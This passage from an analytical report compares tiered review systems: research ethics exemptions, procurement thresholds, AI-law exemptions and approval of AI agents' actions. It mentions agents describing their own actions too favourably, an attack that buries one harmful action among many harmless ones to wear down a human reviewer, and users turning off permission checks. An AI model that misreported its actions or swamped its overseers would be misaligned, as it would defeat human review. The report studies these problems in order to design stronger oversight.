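| 2025 | 1,191 | 2,799 | 30% |

Most of the fall came before the toolkit, so the toolkit can't have caused that part. Between 2018 and 2022 the lighter route lost 907 studies a year, but the other reviews fell too, by 322, so studies seem to have left the system altogether. That fits the authority's other explanation, the changes to student research, better than a mass transfer of misrouted studies to full committees.

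Since 2022 the lighter route has gained 360 studies a year, while the other routes have lost 417. Cautious applicants may have learned from the toolkit that their studies had always qualified for the lighter route, and others may have learned which answers lead to it. The totals can't distinguish between these explanations, but a close review of a random sample of studies that took the lighter route could.

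### Researchers' own exemption decisions

The best measurement of self-classification comes from an American pilot that ran from 2014 to 2017. The Federal Demonstration Partnership, a group of federal agencies and universities that tries to reduce paperwork, built an online questionnaire that let researchers decide whether their own studies were exempt. Ten universities ran 542 studies through it, and their boards judged the same studies independently.

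According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Using an Automated Wizard to Process Minimal-Risk Research*, the wizard reached a decision in 264 of 542 cases and matched the board in 81% of those 264. It flagged about 30% of the 542 for closer review, for example because they involved children or prisoners. In another 120 cases, the answers suggested that the researcher was struggling with the definitions of "research" and "human subjects".

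That leaves about 50 disagreements. In at least ten, the university was applying stricter criteria than the federal rules, and in up to 23, the researcher had misunderstood the exempt categories. A test of self-classification should count those misunderstandings as disagreements. Excluding only the ten cases of local strictness gives 85% agreement, compared with the 94% that the Association for Psychological Science suggests might have been reached without either group. The 85% also covers only the studies that remained after the wizard had set aside many of the harder ones.

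The published summary doesn't report how many of the errors led to lighter review than the board would have given. More importantly, the researchers had little reason to game the pilot. Temple University's *IRB Wizard*, the instructions for one of the participating universities, describes the wizard's verdict as unofficial. The researcher filed it with an ordinary application, and the board made the decision. The pilot therefore measures honest error fairly well but hardly measures gaming. If a university made the wizard's verdict final and the error rate then rose well above the pilot's, gaming would be one possible reason.

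### Relabelling and choosing a lenient board

A researcher can avoid review entirely by calling a project quality improvement. *Many quality improvement studies are research needing IRB review* quotes a researcher, Lindenauer, who believes that many hospital departments and review boards have a "don't ask, don't tell" arrangement, because the departments want to avoid delay and the boards want to avoid more work. This is one person's impression, but such gaming would be hard to detect because the reviewers benefit from it too.

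*Self-certification tool formalizes process to decide between QI and research* reports that formal submissions to one institution's board fell 30% in the first year after staff were allowed to certify their own projects as quality improvement. They fell another 30% in the second year, which would leave about half. The board's office was pleased because it could spend more time on expedited reviews. But submissions could have fallen because staff stopped sending in projects that never needed review, or because they started certifying projects that did.

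Project descriptions don't settle it either. Guidance from Brown University advises staff to avoid the words "research" and "study" for quality-improvement projects, because those words may bring in requirements that don't apply. The advice is sensible for an honest clinician, but it means a checker who searches for "research" will miss honest and dishonest projects alike.

Applicants can also get lighter review by choosing a lenient board. *Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009) describes how the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, ran an undercover test of independent boards, which review studies for a fee. Investigators invented a medical device company, a researcher with a forged licence and a risky device for use inside women after surgery. They sent the study to three boards that seemed to require little initial paperwork. Two asked such searching questions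 that the investigators gave up, and a member of one called the study the riskiest thing they had seen on the board. The third approved it unanimously, and its minutes described the device as "probably very safe". That board had accepted the investigators' claim that the Food and Drug Administration had cleared the device. A search of the agency's public database would have shown that the claim was false.

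The investigators also created a fake board whose only office was a mailbox, and advertised "Fast Approval!" One real company sent it a study involving invasive surgery, and five others inquired. According to Medical Device Daily, the chairman of the congressional subcommittee wanted to know whether researchers shop for quick, cheap boards. The test proved that a determined applicant could find a lenient board, but it could not show how often real applicants look for one, because the six companies may have wanted speed, a low price or a board with room in its schedule.

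Coast IRB, the board that approved the fake device, soon closed and had to find new boards for about 300 active trials, as CenterWatch's *Coast IRB to Close in Wake of GAO Investigation* reports. The closure is a strong warning to other boards, but it does nothing to deter applicants from shopping for a lenient one. A rule requiring applicants to disclose earlier rejections would deter them. The FDA considered such a rule in 2002 and dropped it in 2006, partly because it had little evidence that shopping was common.

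Surveys provide a little more evidence. In an anonymous survey, Martinson, Anderson and de Vries (2005, *Scientists Behaving Badly*) asked several thousand US scientists about their own conduct over the previous three years. Only 0.3% admitted ignoring major requirements for research on people, but 7.6% admitted getting around minor ones. The rates may be higher among scientists who do such research, because the sample included others who don't. The survey had no question about choosing a lighter tier of review.

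This is thin evidence about gaming. It shows that people make many honest mistakes and that opportunities to cheat exist, but nobody seems to have measured how often researchers deliberately steer a study to lighter review.

### Contracts just below the threshold

Public procurement has better evidence, because contracts have prices and the rules usually tighten above a fixed price. If nobody is deliberately keeping contracts below that threshold, the number of contracts should fall smoothly as their value rises past it. A cluster just below the threshold with a gap just above it, a pattern economists call *bunching*, suggests steering.

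Palguta and Pertold (2017), in *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts*, studied a Czech reform that let officials choose which firms to invite to bid for contracts below certain values. After the reform, contracts began to bunch just below the new thresholds, and those contracts were about three times as likely to go to firms with anonymous owners. Honest error is unlikely to explain bunching that began with the reform and occurred just below its thresholds.

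Bunching just below a threshold doesn't always mean that heavier review would have been better. In *Rules Versus Discretion in Public Procurement* (2021), Carril also found bunching in US federal contracts, but concluded that the extra rules above the threshold cost more than the waste they prevented. If many people steer cases below a threshold, it may be too low.

The benefits office can look for bunching in its own logs. Suppose a person must approve any deduction above $50. Based on deductions of other sizes, the office expects about 200 a month between $41 and $50 and 180 between $51 and $60. It finds 320 and 60, so about 120 seem to have ended up below the limit instead of above it. The cause may be innocent, such as a standard instalment of $45. To find out, the office can raise the limit to $60 at one branch. A standard instalment would stay at $45, but if the excess moves to just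 below $60, someone or something is choosing amounts to stay under the limit.

### Exits from the stricter tier in AI law

AI laws have thresholds too, but most of them depend on judgements that the regulated party makes first. Under Article 6(3) of the EU's AI Act, a system on the high-risk list can escape that tier if it poses no significant risk of harm. It has to meet at least one of four conditions:

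- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a person's earlier assessment unless someone properly reviews it.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment.

A system that profiles people never qualifies for lighter review. The provider decides for itself whether its system qualifies, writes down its reasons before putting the system on the market, and shows them to the authorities if they ask.

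The provider must also register the exempted system in an EU database. The European Commission proposed in 2025 to drop this duty, but the Council and the Parliament restored it in their agreement of May 2026. Regulators need the database entries to know which exempted systems they can sample. No record exists yet of how companies use the exemption, because the duties it lets them escape don't start until December 2027.

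It is easy to apply the term "preparatory" too generously. Suppose a lender's model sorts loan applications into "likely", "unclear" and "unlikely" before an officer reads them. The lender could call that preparation, but if officers approve nearly everything in the first pile and refuse nearly everything in the last, the model is effectively making those decisions. If the lender keeps records of the officers' decisions, a reviewer can use them to settle the question instead of relying on the lender's description of its process. A model that scores individuals would probably count as profiling anyway, which rules out lighter review in many of the worst cases.

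US federal policy offers a similar way to avoid stricter review. The White House memo lists uses that it presumes to be high-impact, but an agency can decide that its own use of a listed system does not meet the definition. This is reasonable for some systems, since any list of uses will include a few harmless ones. But the agency that wants to run the system also decides whether it meets the definition, which depends on whether the output is a "principal basis" for a decision. An agency can avoid the high-impact label by adding an employee who glances at the output. Publishing each of these decisions with its reasons would let outsiders check whether the employee does more than that.

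New York City's law on hiring algorithms can stop applying once a person is nominally involved in the decision. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated hiring tools have had to commission a yearly bias audit, publish a summary and notify applicants. The city's rules cover a tool only if employers rely on its output alone, give it more weight than any other factor, or let it override other conclusions, including a person's. Each employer decides for itself whether it uses a tool in one of these ways.

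In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. They found 18 published audits and 13 notices to applicants. An outsider can't tell whether the other employers were breaking the law, using no automated hiring tool, or using one they had decided was outside the law, so the study doesn't establish how many broke it. It does show that the law gives a regulator almost no evidence to act on, because an employer that decides its tool is exempt doesn't have to report or explain that decision. If the law required a one-page statement of why a tool was exempt, there would at least be a record of any false answer.

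### Broad permissions in Claude Code

Claude Code's users can openly exempt its actions from review by changing their settings. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Five percent allowed every shell command. Another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python, which runs whatever code it receives, so in practice these rules also allow almost anything. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

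Sixty-two percent of users had either used the mode that bypasses permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

These figures probably include both honest mistakes and deliberate avoidance of review. A developer who starts a session in bypass mode knows she is turning off review, most likely because she is tired of prompts. A developer who allows Python may think she has approved a single familiar program. "Gaming" is a harsh word for either choice, since the product offers both settings and the developer usually bears the loss herself. The word fits better when she works on her employer's systems and her employer wanted the prompts.

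Auto mode suspends the broad rules and keeps the narrower ones. It doesn't change the user's settings file, so the broad rules apply again as soon as she leaves auto mode. An organisation that doesn't want to leave the choice of mode to each developer has to lock it centrally.

### When gaming doesn't pay

Random audits can deter gaming as well as find it. Let *S* be what an applicant saves by getting lighter review, *a* the chance that the office audits her case, *e* the chance that the audit detects the gaming, and *F* the penalty. Gaming gains her *S* and costs her *a* × *e* × *F* on average, so it doesn't pay if

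*a* × *e* × *F* > *S*

Suppose the lighter tier saves the branch manager $200 in staff time and delay, and audits always detect gaming. A 1% audit rate then deters her only if the penalty exceeds $20,000 ($200 / 0.01). At a 10% rate, the penalty must exceed $2,000. The table gives the minimum penalty in other cases.

| Share of cases audited | Saving $200, certain detection | Saving $200, half detected | Saving $50, certain detection |
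|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $20,000 | $40,000 | $5,000 |
| 5% | $4,000 | $8,000 | $1,000 |
| 10% | $2,000 | $4,000 | $500 |
| 25% | $800 | $1,600 | $200 |

The 10% row is more realistic than the 1% row. A huge penalty with very few audits is the cheapest scheme on paper, but no manager will fine a colleague $20,000 over a form, and a penalty that nobody expects doesn't deter. Research on crime also generally finds that the likelihood of getting caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment.

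Detection can be far from certain. New York State's comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city agency enforcing the hiring law had examined 32 companies and found one apparent violation, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies. If all 17 were real, the agency's detection rate was about 6%, and every penalty in the table's first column would have to be 17 times as large. The law's actual fines are at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, although each day of use counts as a separate violation.

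The penalty must also spare honest mistakes. The American wizard's classifications differed from the boards' in 19% of cases, even though researchers had little reason to cheat. If the office audits 100 self-classified forms and finds a similar rate, fining each error $2,000 would punish about 19 people, most of whom had misread something. Heavy penalties also fill the panel with doubtful cases that didn't need heavy review. Suppose the office sets the expected penalty, *a* × *e* × *F*, at $1,000, five times the saving. An honest manager who sees more than a one-in-five chance that the lighter tier is wrong will then do better to choose the heavier one.

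Limiting the penalty to deliberate gaming avoids this, but makes the penalty harder to apply. The EU's AI Act draws this distinction. A provider that wrongly classes its system as outside the high-risk tier must correct it, and faces a fine for misclassification if the authority establishes that it meant to get around the rules. If auditors can prove intent in only a quarter of the gamed cases they examine, *e* is 25%, and the penalty needed at a 10% audit rate rises from $2,000 to $8,000.

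The same calculation gives a rough idea of how many exempted systems European authorities would need to check. Suppose the high-risk duties cost a provider €200,000 and the fine is €15 million. If checks always detected violations and authorities could always prove intent, they would have to check at least one exempted system in 75. If they could prove intent only a quarter of the time, they would have to check about one in 19.

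Withdrawing the privilege of self-classification for a year is a better penalty for colleagues than a fine. Suppose a branch proposes 50 light-tier tasks a year and saves $200 on each. Losing the privilege costs it $10,000, so an audit rate just above 2% is enough to deter it from gaming a single form, if audits always detect gaming. The penalty grows with the branch's use of the lighter tier, and a manager can impose it without ruining anyone. If an honest branch loses the privilege by mistake, its work is delayed, but it isn't disgraced.

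If an AI agent classifies its own tasks, the team that runs it should be the one to lose the privilege.

### Better questions, independent assignment and faster review

Audits do little about honest mistakes except find a few of them. Suppose the office receives 1,000 forms a year, and 100 of them wrongly claim the lighter tier, 80 by mistake and 20 deliberately. Auditing 10% of the forms, with a sufficient penalty, might deter most of the 20 but would find only about eight of the 80 mistakes.

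In *Smarter proportional research ethics review*, Allen, Israel and Thomson advise against asking applicants whether their project is low-risk. They recommend asking specific trigger questions with follow-ups, having an experienced officer confirm the result, and recording the answers so that the institution can later test whether the form sorts cases correctly. The screening wizard's designers learned the same lesson when their first version did not properly check for sensitive topics in studies that recorded identities. The revised version sends the board studies with identifiable data on topics such as drug use, criminal behaviour or immigration status.

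Specific questions won't stop a determined liar, but they make the lie easier to expose. A manager can always defend "low risk" as an opinion, whereas an auditor can check "Staff will read every letter before it goes out" against the logs. Specific questions therefore raise *e* and make it easier to tell a lie from a mistake. Where another record exists, the office should check the answer against it at once, as the board in the undercover test could have done with the device's FDA clearance.

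Having someone independent assign the level of review takes that decision away from the person who benefits from lighter review. HHS has long recommended that someone other than the researcher decide whether a study is exempt, because the researcher has a conflict of interest, but its rules don't require this. It would also let researchers fill in a yes-or-no checklist, file it with an office and start at once, provided the answers lead to correct decisions. Iowa State University limits its exemption wizard to studies without outside funding or conflicts of interest. Whatever the reason, these limits exclude many of the researchers with the most to gain from a quick start. UC Irvine's *EQUIP TIPS quality improvement project vs. research* (2022), by contrast, says that departments oversee studies that researchers have exempted themselves. This is a weaker safeguard, because a department often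 wants the study to start as much as the researcher does.

The independent assigner also has a bias, usually towards caution, because she may be blamed for a study that goes wrong but gets no thanks for one that starts early. Loe, Winkelman and Robertson examined the policies of the top 50 US research institutions in *An Assessment of the Human Subjects Protection Review Process for Exempt Research* (2016). They found that exempt research often went through the same process as non-exempt research, and called this "over-compliance". A university official in Young's article attributes the habit to fears of litigation and bad headlines. An office that uses independent assigners should therefore count the cases they assign too much review as well as those they assign too little.

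Spending five minutes on each of the 1,000 forms would cost $3,000 at $36 an hour, a modest price if it catches most of the 100. Software can assign the tier for an agent's individual actions at almost no cost. An agent may describe its own action too favourably, so the software should base the tier on what the action would do, not on the agent's account of it.

Making heavy review faster reduces the motive to steer cases to lighter review. If the office reduces the saving from lighter review to $50, down from $200, the minimum penalty needed to deter steering at a 10% audit rate drops from $2,000 to $500. Unlike the other remedies, faster review also helps honest applicants, who lose less when their cases go to heavy review by mistake.

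The UK figures are a reason not to expect too much from speed alone. Between 2017 and 2020 the lighter route took 19 days on average and full review took 30, according to the HRA's *Proportionate ethics review*. By 2025 the gap had narrowed from eleven days to eight or nine. The lighter route's share of applications fell during the earlier period and rose between 2022 and 2025. If applicants had been choosing mainly for speed, that share should have been higher when the gap was wider. Too much else changed for this to be a proper test, but it suggests that most UK applicants were not choosing their route to save a week.

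Programmers seem more sensitive to delay. According to Anthropic, the payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because its engineers were growing tired of prompts and moving towards turning off permission checks altogether. The automated check refuses an action in about 10% of sessions, so the engineers get some review that they would have avoided in bypass mode. Anthropic has also stopped charging users on several plans for the extra computing the check requires, which removes another reason to switch it off.

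## Matching the caseload to the reviewers

Faster review removes much of the reason to steer cases, but it needs enough reviewers for the caseload, and ethics boards have often had too few.

### Overload at ethics boards

The best-known account of the problem is the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Institutional Review Boards* (1998). Its inspectors visited six large academic health centres and collected information from about 75 boards. At the centres, reviews of new studies had risen by an average of 42% in five years, while many boards still had the same staff and budget. A board with 42% more studies and no more staff has about 30% less time for each study.

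The centres' most recent board meetings typically lasted two and a half hours. On average, the agenda held 18 new studies, 9 expedited reviews, 43 changes to approved studies and 21 reports of harm to participants. That is 91 items, or one every 99 seconds. Many boards coped by having a few members read each study beforehand and summarise it for the rest. At some, the board barely discussed a study unless one of those members raised a concern. This is close to expedited review, except that the study has to wait for a full meeting.

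Studies already under way got the least attention. One board approved several yearly reviews and changes in the last 15 minutes of its meeting. A member of another board told the inspectors he checked the yearly summaries for deaths and generally asked no questions if there were none.

The inspectors did not audit individual boards or cases, and they did not claim widespread harm to participants. They had chosen some of the country's busiest research centres. In a companion report on boards with few studies, the HHS Office of Inspector General found no large rise in volume, but many of those boards had less than one full-time employee for all their paperwork. Nearly two years later, according to CancerNetwork, the inspector general found that regulators had enacted few of the recommended reforms.

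Newer national evidence is mostly about inspections of the boards. GAO, the congressional office that ran the undercover test, counts about 2,300 boards in the United States in *Institutional Review Boards* (2023). OHRP aims for three or four routine inspections a year, and the FDA averaged 133 a year between 2010 and 2021. At that combined rate, inspecting every board once would take about 17 years. Neither agency has assessed how well the boards protect people.

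GAO also found that independent boards, which charge a fee, reviewed 48% of research on investigational drugs in 2021, up from 25% in 2012. One expert praised the training and resources of staff at boards with private-equity backing, but most of the experts feared that pressure for profit or speed could leave those boards less focused on harm to participants. Money can evidently relieve a shortage of reviewers, but it may also change what they are rewarded for.

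UCCS's *IRB Data for Fiscal Year 2025* (2025) reports that 61% of reviews at this University of Colorado campus were in the exempt tier, 27% were in the expedited tier and only 2% went before the full board. Applications rose by 10% that year, yet exempt and expedited reviews took an average of 12 working days, which suggests that a small board can keep up when few studies are risky.

Counting only new studies understates a review board's work. The University of Minnesota's *IRB Performance & Metrics* lists 4,738 active studies in January 2026 and 902 exempt decisions during 2025. The board also receives 600 to 700 replies a month from researchers it has asked for changes or explanations. Reviewers of AI decisions should expect similar follow-up work, since an agent whose proposal is refused often submits another.

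### Whether lighter tiers save time

A lighter tier saves reviewers' time, but it doesn't always get the applicant an answer sooner.

In a sample of 277 protocols at ten large boards of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, review took 112 days on average. Expedited reviews were 44 days shorter than full-board reviews. Exempt reviews were not significantly shorter, because a separate research and development committee added time. Excluding that time, they were 21 days shorter than full-board reviews. Review time depended more on the board than on the tier. After adjusting for tier, the slowest board took about 100 days longer than the fastest.

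The UK's lighter route has a similar limit. Between July and September 2024, its ethics review took a median of 19 days, according to the Health Research Authority. For studies that also needed the authority's wider approval, which includes checks on governance and legal compliance, the median was 43 days.

An older English case shows how much work the other checks can involve. Petrova and Barclay (2019), in *Research approvals iceberg*, counted 491 exchanges with 89 people over the approvals for one study of interviews and questionnaires, which a governance officer had called "low-key". In its reply, *The importance of a proportionate, risk-based approach to ethics approval* (2019), the regulator, the Health Research Authority, points out that the researchers first applied in 2013, before it reformed the approval system in 2016. The later figure of 43 days is far below the two years that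 study took, but the other checks still take longer than the ethics review.

Several American institutions publish their review times by tier. Indiana University's *IU HRPP Quarterly Report* compares its medians with those of accredited programmes nationally. UT Southwestern, a medical centre in Dallas, gives monthly medians. The Mount Sinai medical school in New York publishes its figures in the *ISMMS 2024 Annual Dashboard Report* and the *Q3 July to September 2025 Quarterly Report*.

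| Median days to a decision | Exempt | Expedited | Full board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accredited US programmes, 2022 | 10 | 18 | 42 |
| Indiana, last quarter of fiscal 2024 | 8 | 15.5 | 21 |
| UT Southwestern, middle month of 13 to December 2024 | 17 | 32 | 48 |
| Mount Sinai, 2023 | n/a | 42 | 55 |
| Mount Sinai, 2024 | n/a | 62 | 59 |
| Mount Sinai, July to September 2025 | n/a | 36 | 60 |

Institutions start timing at different points, so the figures are comparable only within a row. Even within a row, some of the gap exists because the lighter tiers contain simpler studies.

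Expedited review, the middle tier, is usually faster than full-board review, but at Mount Sinai it lost that advantage for a year. The median time for full-board review hardly changed, while the expedited median rose by 20 days and then fell by 26. One possible reason is that a board meets on fixed dates, which forces decisions, while a busy expedited reviewer has no deadline. An office that wants its middle tier to be quick should therefore give it a deadline too.

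### The Claude Code trial

People who approve an AI agent's actions can become overloaded within an afternoon. In the best measurement, a trial by Anthropic, 1,053 paid testers caught 13.6% of the planted dangerous commands, while the automated check caught 89%. Given the sample size, the human figure has a margin of error of about two percentage points.

The testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. The testers who had already seen 50 prompts may have been hasty from the start, in which case fatigue explains less of the drop.

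Fatigue also can't explain most of the misses. Even if every tester had done as well as those early in a session, they would still have missed 83% of the commands, so breaks alone would have helped very little. The prompts interrupted testers who were trying to write code, so many may never have started to read carefully.

The 97% approval rate in ordinary use proves little by itself, because most prompts are harmless. It is more telling that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them, compared with 3% of single requests. Many of those rejections must come from people who wanted something done differently, but the rejections still show that people read plans.

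The testers had no projects of their own to protect, but Anthropic also has some evidence from real projects that supports the same conclusion. A model graded the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged. Of these flagged sessions, 6.3% of those in which people approved actions themselves contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those that used the automated check. This is weaker evidence than a trial because people chose their own mode, and those who chose the check may have been doing safer work.

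The headline comparison also leaves out safe commands that were wrongly blocked. A check that blocked everything would have caught 100% of the dangerous commands. The company was also testing its own product. It still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. That advice makes sense only if a person who reviews a few important actions does much better than one who clicks through dozens. This is plausible, but the trial didn't measure it.

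The benefits office's reviewers are in a better position than the testers because reviewing is their job and they have minutes for each case. The office shouldn't assume either the trial's 13.6% or its own figure of 50%.

### When more review catches less

If reviewers' attention falls as cases accumulate, sending them more cases can let more harm through. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates this with 125 coding-agent actions, many of them deliberately hard to judge. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes until reaching capacity. Each further case lowers the detection rate by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%.

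When the reviewer had a capacity of 25 cases, sending her every action let 57% of the dangerous ones through. The best policy sent her 64% of the actions and let 42% of the dangerous ones through, including those the software wrongly passed without asking her. With a capacity of 50, the best policy sent her 72% of the actions and let 22% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 39% when she was sent every action.

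An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding one bad action among many harmless ones. When the simulated software escalated 88% of harmless actions, adding 50 harmless actions was enough to get the bad one approved 40% of the time. When it escalated only 26%, the attack needed about 100 harmless actions to succeed at all.

Turan states that these results follow from an assumed fatigue curve. Real reviewers aren't perfect when fresh, and nobody has fitted the curve to people who review agents for a living. But the effect requires only a modest decline. Suppose a reviewer in the benefits office catches 50% of harmful actions in her first 50 cases of the day and 15% after that, roughly the same proportional drop as in the Claude Code trial. If she gets 50 cases a day, of which 2% are harmful, she catches one harmful action every two days. If another 40 cases, of which only 0.1% are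 harmful, are shuffled in, her average detection rate falls to 34% and she catches one harmful action about every three days.

### Loss of skill

A tired reviewer may recover overnight, but Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that extended use of automation also gradually erodes the skills reviewers need.

The starting point is a 1983 paper by Lisanne Bainbridge on the "irony of automation". The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared she is to step in when it fails. An experienced caseworker in the benefits office can recognize a forged medical letter because she has handled hundreds of genuine ones. After two years of approving an agent's summaries, she may have lost that skill, and a colleague who started after the office adopted agents may never develop it.

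Mitchell and colleagues add that the damage could be self-reinforcing. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems partly on whether users approve of the systems' actions. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, the systems may learn to write smooth, oversimplified plans, which are even easier to approve without thinking.

One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine only returns results for a person to judge, while an agent acts, and its overseer has to keep track of a plan already under way. That difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't learn the new task. The reply comes from a position paper, and much of the paper's evidence concerns other kinds of automation or people who use AI to write. The Claude Code trial can't show whether people adapt over time, because it followed each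 tester for a single session.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers regularly do the underlying work without AI. This precaution is fairly cheap. If the benefits office set aside a tenth of reviewers' time for it, the office would need about 11% more reviewers, but would also get independent decisions to compare with the agents'.

### How many reviewers the office needs

The office set the boundaries between tiers on the assumption that a single review would take five minutes and a panel case would take each member 15 minutes. Suppose it now times real cases and finds that a single review takes four minutes and a panel case takes each member 30 minutes, including discussion. A reviewer can spend six hours a day on cases.

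| Tier | Cases a day | Time per case | Hours a day | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 900 | 4 minutes | 60 | 10 |
| Panel of three | 100 | 3 × 30 minutes | 150 | 25 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 210 | 35 |

The panel handles a tenth of the reviewed cases but uses 71% of the review time. At $36 an hour, a panel case now costs $54 and a single review $2.40, which raises the threshold for using the panel to an expected loss of $172. The expected loss from a cancellation was $100, assuming a 5% chance of error and a loss of $2,000. To keep cancellations with the panel, the office has to value the loss from a wrong one at more than $3,440. A manager could defend that figure if some of the claimants would lose their homes.

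Small errors in assigning tiers have a large effect on staffing. If the office over-tiers 5% of the 9,000 automatic actions, single reviewers get 450 more cases each day, which add 30 hours of work and require five more full-time people. Over-tiering into the panel is worse, because moving 5% of the 900 single reviews up adds only 45 cases but nearly 65 hours, which requires 11 more people. Ethics boards at most of the sites in Green's study made this kind of error too.

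### Why waits grow steeply

Thirty-five reviewers can do 210 hours of work a day only if they are never idle, but cases don't arrive evenly. When few arrive, some reviewers have nothing to do, and they can't save that time for later. When many arrive at once, a queue forms, and a team with no spare time never catches up. The office therefore needs more than 35 reviewers, and it needs 39 to keep them busy no more than 90% of the time.

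For a single reviewer, if cases arrive at random and vary widely in length, the average wait before she starts on a case is

*t* × *u* / (1 − *u*)

where *t* is the average time per case and *u* is the share of her time that she is busy. The wait depends on her idle time, 1 − *u*, which shrinks quickly in proportion as she approaches full use. With four-minute cases, the average wait is 16 minutes if she is busy 80% of the time, 36 minutes at 90%, 76 minutes at 95%, and more than six and a half hours at 99%.

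Sharing one queue among reviewers greatly reduces waiting, because no case waits for a busy reviewer while another is free. The table shows the results of the standard queueing formulas for the 900 single reviews, which are exactly enough work for ten people.

| Reviewers | Share of time busy | Average wait, one shared queue | Average wait, a queue for each reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |
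| 11 | 91% | 2.7 minutes | 40 minutes |
| 12 | 83% | 0.9 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 13 | 77% | 0.4 minutes | 13 minutes |

With a shared queue, adding an eleventh reviewer turns an endless backlog into a wait of under three minutes. These waits are averages over many ordinary days. Waits would be longer if the agents sent most of their requests first thing in the morning, or if several reviewers were ill.

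The panel is harder to staff because three people have to be free at the same time. If the panels have fixed members, 100 half-hour cases need eight and a third panels, which rounds up to nine, or 27 people instead of 25.

### Backlog or haste

Suppose the office has 35 reviewers and its over-tiering has raised the work to 240 hours a day, 30 more than the reviewers can do. Those 30 hours of work can go undone in two ways.

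If reviewers spend the proper time on each case, the backlog grows by 450 single reviews a day and reaches 9,000 cases after 20 working days. Correcting the over-tiering then stops the growth but doesn't clear the queue, because 35 reviewers have no time to spare. Five extra reviewers would clear it in another 20 working days.

If the office allows no case to wait, reviewers must work faster. If the single reviews absorb the whole shortage, reviewers have 60 hours to complete 1,350 of them, which leaves 2 minutes 40 seconds for each instead of four minutes.

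The UK's lighter route developed a backlog in late 2023. Applications were about 30% above normal between August and November, according to the Health Research Authority. The median review time rose to 26 days in the last quarter of the year, past the 21-day target, and fell back to 18 days in the next quarter. A high but steady caseload had not caused similar delays. The median was 17 days in 2018, when the route handled 1,738 studies, and 18 days in 2022, when it handled fewer than half as many.

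The American boards of 1998, with 91 items in a meeting, are an example of haste. Haste is more dangerous than a queue because it is harder to see. People notice a queue, and regulators publish waiting times. If a reviewer stops reading the cases, waiting times look excellent, and the office will find out only if it measures how many harmful cases she catches. The boards the inspectors visited mostly judged themselves by the absence of serious problems or complaints, which would not have revealed hurried reviews.

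A backlog can also do hidden harm, since people tired of waiting may go ahead without permission. Petrova and Barclay cite a survey of social researchers who had applied for ethics approval in the UK's health service. Fifteen percent had at some point started a study without applying for the approval it needed, and 12% had started one before the approval arrived.

### Closing the gap

The remedy that takes the fewest resources is to send reviewers fewer cases. Returning the 450 over-tiered actions to the log removes the 30-hour shortage without taking review time from the serious cases. But these actions are hard to identify. A long run of approvals doesn't prove that a type of action is harmless, because tired reviewers approve nearly everything. Someone has to look closely at a sample before returning that type to the log.

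Batching saves time on related cases. Mitchell and colleagues describe an agent that completes a logical unit of work and then presents all its changes at once. Suppose half of the 900 single reviews come in groups of ten similar actions, and each group takes 12 minutes to review instead of 40. Batching would then save 21 hours of review time a day. It works only if nothing in the group takes effect before approval, so the first action has to wait for the tenth. A reviewer may also approve all ten after reading three, which is a good reason to put the most unusual action at the top.

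A cap on each reviewer's daily cases helps reviewers stay attentive but doesn't reduce the total work. Ten reviewers who share 900 cases handle 90 each. With a cap of 50, the office needs 18 reviewers. Each spends three hours and 20 minutes on reviews, so the total is still 60 hours. The eight extra reviewers must come from elsewhere in the office, and all 18 need other useful work for the rest of the day. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this kind of rotation. If all 900 cases were changes of bank details, with an expected loss of $10 each, and detection fell after 50 cases as in the earlier example, the cap would prevent about $1,400 of harm a day. Without the extra reviewers, it would leave 400 cases a day unreviewed.

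Hiring five more reviewers would cost $1,080 a day for the 30 hours. This is the straightforward answer to a caseload that really needs review, but recruitment and training take months, and the office must be careful to add reviewers rather than another stage of review. *Scientific Review Committees as part of institutional review of human participant research* describes institutions that introduced or changed a separate committee to judge a study's science. Afterward, the median time for the ethics board's own review rose from 24 days to 30, and more studies had to go back to the board a second time. This was a before-and-after comparison, so something else may have slowed the boards, but it provides no evidence that an extra committee would lighten their work.

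The last option is to slow the agents down. The benefits office controls how fast its agents work, whereas an ethics board can't tell researchers when to apply. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) lists oversight that saturates faster than people can intervene as one way that systems of agents can fail. Limiting the number of requests waiting for approval prevents this. While the queue is full, agents work on tasks that don't need review.

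Slowing the agents moves the wait from the reviewers to the claimants, so the office has to choose which work to delay. The day's 20 cancellations take the panel 30 hours to review, and postponing them would eliminate the shortage. Those claimants would keep receiving their money, although some may later have to repay it. Delaying corrections to underpaid benefits would hurt the underpaid claimants immediately.

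Postponement works for a temporary surge, like the British one in 2023. If the shortage lasts, the office should cut the needless cases before hiring more reviewers, because new reviewers given the same harmless requests will soon approve them just as automatically.

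## Choosing reviewers and depth of review for each tier

The benefits office's panel decides a tenth of the reviewed cases but uses 71% of the reviewers' time. The panel is worthwhile only if its three members catch harm that one reviewer would miss. The case for ethics boards depends on the same assumption.

### What a full board adds

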